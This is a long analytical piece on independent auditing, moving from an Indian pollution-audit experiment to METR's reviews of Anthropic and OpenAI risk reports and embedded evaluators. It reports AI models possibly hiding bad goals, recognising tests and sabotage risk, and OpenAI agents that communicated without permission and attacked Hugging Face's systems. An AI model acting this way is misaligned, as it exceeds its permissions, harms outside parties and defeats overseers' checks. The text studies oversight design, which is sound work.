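About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Part of the difference came from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, claims a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. The original paper does not express the result that way, and it found no clear fall in air pollution.

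The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports only where they expected the regulator to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

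The experiment left plants at least two ways to hide pollution. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. Plants could also skip the audit, and roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year. Some of these had closed or did not qualify, but others risked the penalty, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that they included especially dirty plants in the control group. An AI company that commissions no assessment of its riskiest system avoids a bad report in the same way.

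### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor chosen by lottery can still invent readings or take a bribe if nobody checks the work. With back-checks but no lottery, auditors would still attract clients by being known as lenient. If only the fee rose, auditors could take the extra money and work as before.

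Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution at the treatment plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. At control plants, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which proposes a system of outside audits for AI, cites the experiment as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool, but the pool was only one of four changes.

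An Italian reform comes closer to a test of random selection alone. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audit their towns' budgets. From December 2012, local offices of the interior ministry drew the auditors by lot, but the rules on auditors' pay and duties stayed the same. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched. The share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%. The improvement was larger where the mayor's last auditor could still have hoped for another term, which suggests that this hope had made auditors lenient.

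The Italian evidence is less direct because it concerns the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits. The lottery also brought in many new auditors and cut local ties, with the share of auditors living in the town they audited falling from 31% to less than 1%. A 2020 working paper by Barone and colleagues found that the reform made town finances worse. Vannutelli attributes the disagreement mainly to the paper's inclusion of regions that the reform did not cover. In 2019 large towns regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee, so their mayors apparently valued the choice.

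Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its own scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random, so that the regulator cannot favour particular auditors either, and plants pay a fixed fee. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment for environmental audits nationwide. But it left the fees to later guidelines, and one clause of its rules still mentions audits that a project's company assigns. A government that adopts random assignment without regular back-checks should not expect an 80% fall in false reports. Duflo and colleagues warn that even with back-checks, the results could fade if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

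### What an honest report costs the assessor

A short calculation shows why the lottery and the back-checks support each other. Suppose an assessor has found a serious problem and can either report it or write a false, favourable report. Let V be the value of future work from the commissioner. The chance of getting that work is q after a favourable report and p after an unfavourable one. If the assessor lies, d is the chance that someone finds out, and S is the penalty. Honesty pays when

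d × S > (q − p) × V

The right side measures repeat-business pressure in money. As an invented example, take V = $200,000, q = 0.9, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 and S = $300,000. An honest report costs the assessor 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000 in expected future work, while a false one carries an expected penalty of only $30,000. To make honesty more profitable, a regulator could raise the penalty above $800,000, raise the chance of detection above 27%, or assign assessors at random. Under random assignment, the report has no influence on who gets the next job, so q equals p and the $80,000 loss disappears.

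The formula leaves out what a dishonest assessor saves by not doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who took the measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more than one who made them up. Auditors assigned by lottery but never checked would still save this amount by inventing the readings. To deter them, the expected penalty has to exceed this saving plus any bribe. The formula also applies only to assessors who know their report is false, so it does not cover unconscious bias.

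Nobody has measured q and p for AI assessors, but Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, measured them for garages that inspect exhaust emissions in California. In Fresno, 38.8% of drivers whose car had passed in 1990 went back to the same garage in 1992, compared with 25.3% of those whose car had failed. If the gap in the example were 13.5 points instead of 40, honesty would cost $27,000, slightly less than the expected penalty. A fine that is sufficient in one market can therefore be too small in another.

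V should also include other clients, who may hear that an assessor is strict. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue. His earlier work found that private inspectors' leniency cut the failure rate from about 40% to 20%, even though garages could earn money repairing cars that failed. AI assessors have far fewer potential clients than a garage, so offending one company could cost them a large part of their income.

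### What carries over to AI

The back-checks worked because a chimney emits a definite amount of dust, and two competent people with the same instrument will roughly agree on it. AI assessors have no such common measure for most risks. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Even a single test can require judgement, as when METR had to decide which of GPT-5.4's successes to count. If assessors' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, honest people would lose money over such judgements and have a reason to guess what the other team would report.

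In a narrower back-check, a second team could run the same test on the same fixed version of a model and see whether it gets the reported score. This would expose invented or careless results, though not a test that was too easy. The teams should also avoid relying on the same AI tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines will probably share its blind spots. If two checks each miss a fault 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 12% of the time when the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

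Random assignment needs a pool of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with bioweapons, a lottery still prevents the company from choosing among them. But all three will soon deal with the company again, perhaps as contractors, and some of their staff may want jobs there, so the report can affect their income even though it does not affect the next draw. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) points out that a publicly appointed auditor still has a conflict of interest if the company buys other services from it, and that public appointment may cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Brundage and colleagues would restrict such services and require a cooling-off period before people move between assessors and the companies they assess.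 These rules matter more when there are few assessors. Assessors also need time to learn how an AI company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex cases such as financial audits.

Even before the experiment, Gujarat's plants also had less control over their audits than AI companies have. The state had already decided which pollutants auditors measured, what the limits were and what the report contained, and the auditor had to send the report to the regulator. The experiment changed who picked, paid and checked the auditors, but the plants had not set the questions in the first place. *Outsider Oversight* recounts that Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants, helped to frame the questions for its own outside audit. An auditor chosen by lottery would have been no better off with the same questions. Paying AI evaluators from a common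 fund, as some have proposed, would not solve this problem either. A public body would also need the power to require access to a company's models before it could usefully assign an assessor by lot.

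## METR's reviews of company risk reports

An auditor in Gujarat who reported honestly could lose the plant as a client. METR takes no fees from the AI companies it assesses, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models and read internal documents, so a company could still punish it by refusing access next time. METR has published many of the terms it worked under between 2023 and late 2026, so readers can see what power the companies had over its findings. Its most detailed work of this kind is checking the reasoning in risk reports, in which an AI company makes a case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

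### Donations and free access

METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies, and *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for evaluating their models. METR can afford to refuse this money, as it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* in August 2026.

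METR has also tightened its rule on gifts from company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current rule, in METR's *Why donate?*, excludes all donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

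The companies still let METR use their models for free, which Barnes listed among METR's conflicting incentives. With its present income, METR could probably pay what other customers pay. Early access matters more than free use. METR produced 12 of the 15 evaluation reports on its published list in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test without permission.

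### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

When METR's staff first assessed GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, they had no right to publish their findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that a non-disclosure agreement covered everything, and that nobody had formally agreed to consider the findings when deciding on a release. METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

METR published a report on GPT-5 in 2025. In a forum comment, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what the report had left out because of OpenAI's review: details of a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these omissions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Listing the kinds of missing material is better than giving a bare assurance, although only METR and OpenAI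 can check Sato's account.

METR opened its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, with a warning that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR (2026) repeated the warning in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, citing the sensitivity of the information as the reason. That explains why lawyers would want to read a draft, but it is harder to see why communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation, should have to approve one. METR did at least tell readers that OpenAI had this power.

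### October 2025: a review that changed the report

Anthropic arranged its first outside review of a risk report as a pilot. The report covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own tampers with research, code or decisions in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It set the scope by writing the argument and choosing the nine routes to catastrophe it covered. It then asked METR to comment on the reasoning and on the passages it planned to withhold from the public.

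METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in an appendix. METR received the full report on 20 August, along with a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of danger. It also got permission to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

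METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Another assumption concerned the model's written reasoning, because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out without giving them up, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

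This episode is good evidence that the review was worth doing. Anthropic corrected an apparently honest mistake because an outsider asked a precise question. It also shows how much METR depended on Anthropic's answers. METR had wanted to check those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by publication. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models.

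METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted some of Anthropic's reasoning, mainly its confidence that the model could not conceal bad motives. METR thought Anthropic had made a good case for this on complex tasks, but that a model might handle simple ones, such as recognising that it was in a test, without writing out its reasoning. If so, the tests of the model's behaviour were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

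An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. METR disclosed these totals but published only the final review, so readers saw an improved report and a milder review, but not the criticisms that had led to the improvements.

METR considered Anthropic's redactions small and justified. They covered matters such as how the company filters its training data, and the public version marked each redaction. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a general description of some of the withheld information. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's own text before publication. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to protect confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes.

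Anthropic published its report and the review together on 28 October. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They said the process led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and to make changes in training meant to keep the models' reasoning honest and readable.

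### March 2026: two versions side by side

For the next report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR published reviews of both Anthropic's original draft and its revision. Anthropic shared the original on 11 February, and METR sent comments on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised draft on 3 March, and METR published both reviews on 12 March. METR (2026) recommended reading the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

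An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor criticisms that the revision had resolved, plus one that Anthropic had already answered privately. One significant criticism was that Anthropic had treated a single stage of training as the main source of bad goals, although other stages could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, so nobody could test whether Opus 4.6 had them. In the second version, METR changed its verdict on Anthropic's first main claim, that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, from "mostly agree" to "agree".

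Publishing both versions lets readers see whether a company got its argument right the first time or repaired a poor one under criticism. Any review of a draft hides this difference if it shows only the final verdict. But Anthropic's answers influenced even the first version. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and it dropped or downgraded several criticisms because of the answers. It marked these cases but often could not give the explanation that had changed its mind. For example, METR withdrew one criticism after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than its predecessors, but the public never learned the explanation.

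METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. Two large objections remained after the revision. The model might have recognised many of the tests as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence for any upper limit on what the model could do unaided. METR was now "uncertain" about whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's checks, although in October it had mostly agreed with a similar claim about Opus 4. Its verdict on the overall risk still stayed almost the same, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

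METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. It thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and taught readers little, though it also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the passages had much influence on METR's conclusions.

Anthropic had more power over METR's text than these mild redactions might suggest. It had a right to remove sensitive information, which METR could have disclosed, and a general right to veto the review. It never used the veto, and it used the right to remove information once, when METR reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model. Anthropic had also agreed that METR could tell people about the review while the work was under way. This was valuable because if METR had announced a review and then published nothing,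 people could have asked why.

### May 2026: sixteen answers to a survey

METR's most critical review concerned automated research. The fear is that a model able to do scientists' work could advance dangerous fields, or AI development itself, faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four kinds of catastrophe and rated the risk of this one "very low", the lowest of its four ratings. METR reviewed the argument for that rating but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which it lacked the expertise to judge.

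Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its tests of independent research, so the rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and later reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

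In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected to almost every step of Anthropic's staff survey. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same, although a 40% chance of such a model would hardly justify calling the risk very low. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

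One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR rated this a significant issue.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them, because experienced programmers in its own randomised trial had overestimated the benefit. That error would make a survey overstate the risk, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic's result might be too low. It is still a reason not to base a safety conclusion on the impressions of 16 people.

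METR also raised two objections to the argument itself. First, Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for every other field because it assumed, without showing why, that models would automate AI research first. Second, it had considered only full automation, but progress could still become dangerously fast if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. An evaluator limited to checking Anthropic's evidence for its own claim might have missed this danger, because the claim didn't cover it. METR was free to raise it, which gave the review something like an open option list.

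METR concluded that the evidence was not enough to establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field during months of public use. METR wrote that without that outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and disagreed with the conclusion.

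METR's rating scale makes the verdict look milder than it was. METR reserves "critical" for flaws that make METR significantly disagree with the company's main conclusion, and it has not used the label in any of the three reviews. An argument can therefore fail completely without being marked critical, as long as METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. Comparing companies by their number of critical issues would thus reveal little about the quality of their arguments. Separate ratings for the argument and the conclusion would avoid this problem, and METR's tables partly provide them.

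The work began on 6 March, when METR received a confidential supplement to the report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, and published both versions on 8 May. The second version accounted for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, one to the miscounted answer and one to a sentence that had omitted the word "modest". METR (2026) again recommended reading the first version. Anthropic still had its veto but removed nothing.

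| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim: very low risk of | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
| Days from start to publication | 69 | 29 | 63 |
| Anthropic's power over the review | To check for confidential material | Redaction and a general veto | Redaction and a general veto |
| Changes under that power | None | One criticism reworded | None |
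| Versions published | The last one | Before and after revision | Before and after expected revision |
| METR on the level of risk | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| METR on the argument | Mostly adequate | Several weak points | Inadequate |

### Four companies in one report

Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which no company had the right to approve. The report covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wrote the risk argument itself, so it no longer had to start from a company's account of the dangers. It concluded that such agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without permission, but could not have kept this up against a serious effort to stop them.

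Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning, and see confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish, and could require METR to publish some of them without naming the company. METR wrote the public report from what remained, sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

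METR said this gave it more access and editorial independence than it had in earlier outside evaluations. The claim seems justified, since OpenAI was still approving METR's reports on single models in June. But a company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. If a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn because it disliked its private report, the public list of participants would look the same. Drug companies could similarly leave disappointing trials unpublished before trial registration was introduced.

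Letting companies leave in secret also weakened what should have been an advantage of assessing several together. If withdrawals were public, a company that left while three rivals stayed would face awkward questions.

METR wrote, with unusual frankness, that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this had influenced the design of the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

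METR listed its omission of weak and marginal claims as an effect of its relationship with the companies. Leaving out such claims is ordinary good editing, but METR's explanation suggests that it might have kept some of them if it had not needed to work with the companies again. METR stood by its conclusions, though readers cannot tell how many claims it dropped. Its decision not to compare companies also protected whichever one performed worst. A customer or regulator might have wanted that comparison more than a verdict on the industry as a whole.

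### How much the negative review proves

The May review of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that a company can give an assessor access, hold a veto over its work, and still let it publish serious disagreement. Anthropic did not visibly punish METR for the review. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and later received more confidential data than ever. In the terms of the calculation for Gujarat's auditors, the chance of being invited back after an unfavourable report is evidently above zero, but we can't tell from one case how much lower it is than after a favourable report.

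Anthropic also had fairly little reason to veto the review, because METR endorsed the rating that mattered most to the company and criticised only how the company had reached it. Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to use its veto if METR judged the risk unacceptable shortly before a launch. That has never happened in these reviews, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would still allow publication.

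METR's verdict came too late to delay the release of Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for months by May. METR explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, from its conclusions, and nothing in the published record indicates that the review delayed any other release. METR's agreement in March and May also depended partly on the absence of disasters since Opus 4.6's release, which no reviewer could have known beforehand. If METR had reviewed the argument for automated research before the release, it would have had a weak survey and its own tests to go on.

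Readers also cannot tell from one critical review how often companies soften criticism. METR had been exchanging comments with Anthropic for seven weeks when it finished the "original" version, so even that harsher text may be milder than METR's first notes. Many changes in such an exchange are improvements, because the company can correct the reviewer's factual errors. To separate corrections from concessions, someone would have to compare the published text with the first draft the reviewer wrote before discussing the findings with the company. METR could deposit such drafts with a third party cleared to read them. None of the three reviews mentions such an arrangement, or a plan METR registered in advance.

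### Anthropic's next report

Anthropic addressed at least one of the May criticisms in its August 2026 report. METR had objected that Anthropic considered only full automation, and the new report covered how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into its products, and judged that its AI research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic might have included this even without METR's criticism, since by August the speedup was probably too obvious to leave out.

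Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of that report. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so and recommended that it request one next time. This would be a modest form of separate selection, since the trust is separate from Anthropic's management but still part of its governance.

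METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic still held a veto in October but removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion.

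The second review, in November, returned to automated research, and this time METR had extensive confidential data as well as the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about more than the quality of the argument, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

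The terms had also changed. Anthropic could remove any confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR used this right in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster.

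That reason is plausible, because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving will often be the research itself. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. In October 2025 METR had seen much less evidence, so Anthropic had little to withhold from readers.

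## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: who chooses, who pays, who edits

Most of METR's reviews began with documents a company chose to send. In the second half of 2026, METR's staff also worked inside the companies, at OpenAI after a security incident and at Anthropic to study how fast its research was moving. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its employees. They can ask follow-up questions and request records that nobody thought to offer. But the company still decides whom to let in, and so far it has kept some power over what they publish.

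### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. The UN's panel discussed this incident in its first brief. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate, and they agreed on terms on 29 July. On 26 August the investigators published a 91-page account and OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

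The investigators were two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a log of messages between agents. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

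The original plan was a two-day visit. At that stage the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample will contain mostly agents that took part in the attack, so it cannot show how typical they were. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and for the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

To test whether this set was complete, the team then picked 100 messages at random from the log and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI also supplied the log, so the check could not detect messages missing from it. The check is still much better than relying on a company's assurance that its records are complete, and other assessors could copy it.

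The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked what they could by hand. Another company's model might have caught some of the mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's model read its transcripts.

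OpenAI also strongly influenced the investigation's scope. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July. In an earlier presentation, it had disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation covered neither. It also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

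Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had previously published as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, and the test had contributed, since many of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The question also suited OpenAI, because flaws in a test are easier to fix than flaws in a model's training.

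OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators marked one cut, about how the company had trained and used the main model involved, and stated that no other cut was important to their conclusions except where they noted this in the text. They also made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to further comments from OpenAI. A company can ask for such edits even if it has no right to demand them. Readers cannot judge how much the edits changed because the earlier draft is not public, whereas METR had published both versions of two of its reviews for Anthropic. The final report is still unflattering to OpenAI, so the edits cannot have removed everything unwelcome.

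### The promises of September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 calling on AI companies to slow down. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

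Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

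Gyges is right about the difference in authority, and nothing either company has announced since removes it. The argument about friendships is weaker as a prediction, because in November METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. Still, working in the same building for months will create more friendships, and a declaration of interests made at the start will not cover them.

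On 22 September, OpenAI published its own list of what it wanted from assessors, with four areas to test and seven principles. One principle was that the company should have time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers cannot exploit an unfixed flaw. The delay makes less sense for a finding such as "the company's safety argument is weak", which no attacker can use. The company could repair the argument before publication, and the report might then mention only the repaired version.

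### A consultancy on the payroll

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. On 18 September, Anthropic announced an agreement under which Accenture's staff will red-team Anthropic's newest models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended. Stanciuc reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding for the evaluation work, but that funding does not exist yet, so Anthropic pays for the work directly.

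Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If its consultants rely on Claude Code when they work for clients, a damning report on Claude would be bad for Accenture's business. But a large customer also has good reason to want to know about dangerous flaws, and Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder to meet because its programmers use Claude Code every day.

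A five-year horizon could make Accenture more independent, because an assessor that does not have to win a new contract every year has less reason to please its client. But this helps only if Anthropic cannot end the contract early, and Anthropic has not published the terms.

The plan for a common fund published by Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, bring the first members together and supply the first money. This would get the fund started quickly, but if the Forum also decided which assessors got the money, the industry as a whole would be choosing them. The researchers in Gujarat doubted that central payment would work without random assignment and repeat measurements.

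### The fight over publication

Both companies had said that evaluators would be free to publish. Amodei wanted them to be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), the two sources said that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

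The companies argued that evaluators could learn how they train their models and take these trade secrets to a rival, either in a report or by changing jobs. This concern is serious because a training method can be very valuable and a few sentences may be enough to give it away. But a third source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power that went into a new model is commercially sensitive, and METR used Anthropic's figures on this when it reviewed the company's first sabotage report.

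The negotiators discussed two ways to prevent leaks without editing reports. In one, company employees would watch the evaluators while they worked. This would protect documents but discourage staff from telling evaluators anything their managers had left out. In October 2025, METR had wanted to speak privately with Anthropic's staff so that they could raise such omissions.

The other idea was to stop evaluators from working for two companies at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, each would depend on a single company for access, and could lose all of its access, rather than part of it, over a critical report. METR has since had agreements with both companies, so they do not seem to have adopted the rule in that form. A rule that covered only individuals would do less damage, though it would still be a significant constraint in a field with a few hundred specialists.

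Anthropic replied to Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Both replies are consistent with the sources' account of the talks, since a company can ask for more than it gets.

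Anthropic has some reason to treat new evaluators differently from old ones, because newcomers are more likely to misread a result, but a right to correct errors would be enough to deal with that. A right of approval means that new evaluators have to earn the freedom to criticise Anthropic from Anthropic itself. Accenture was new to this work in September, so Anthropic presumably has this right over Accenture's reports. If so, Anthropic chooses Accenture, pays it and can overrule it.

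Reuters also saw a contract with very different terms. As Stan describes it, it states that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would go further than any terms METR has disclosed.

### What METR could publish from inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received desks and company equipment, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

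The first large result came three weeks later, in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had been working on it since 12 August, before the promises were made. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the study for eleven weeks, which included about fifteen interviews. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models.

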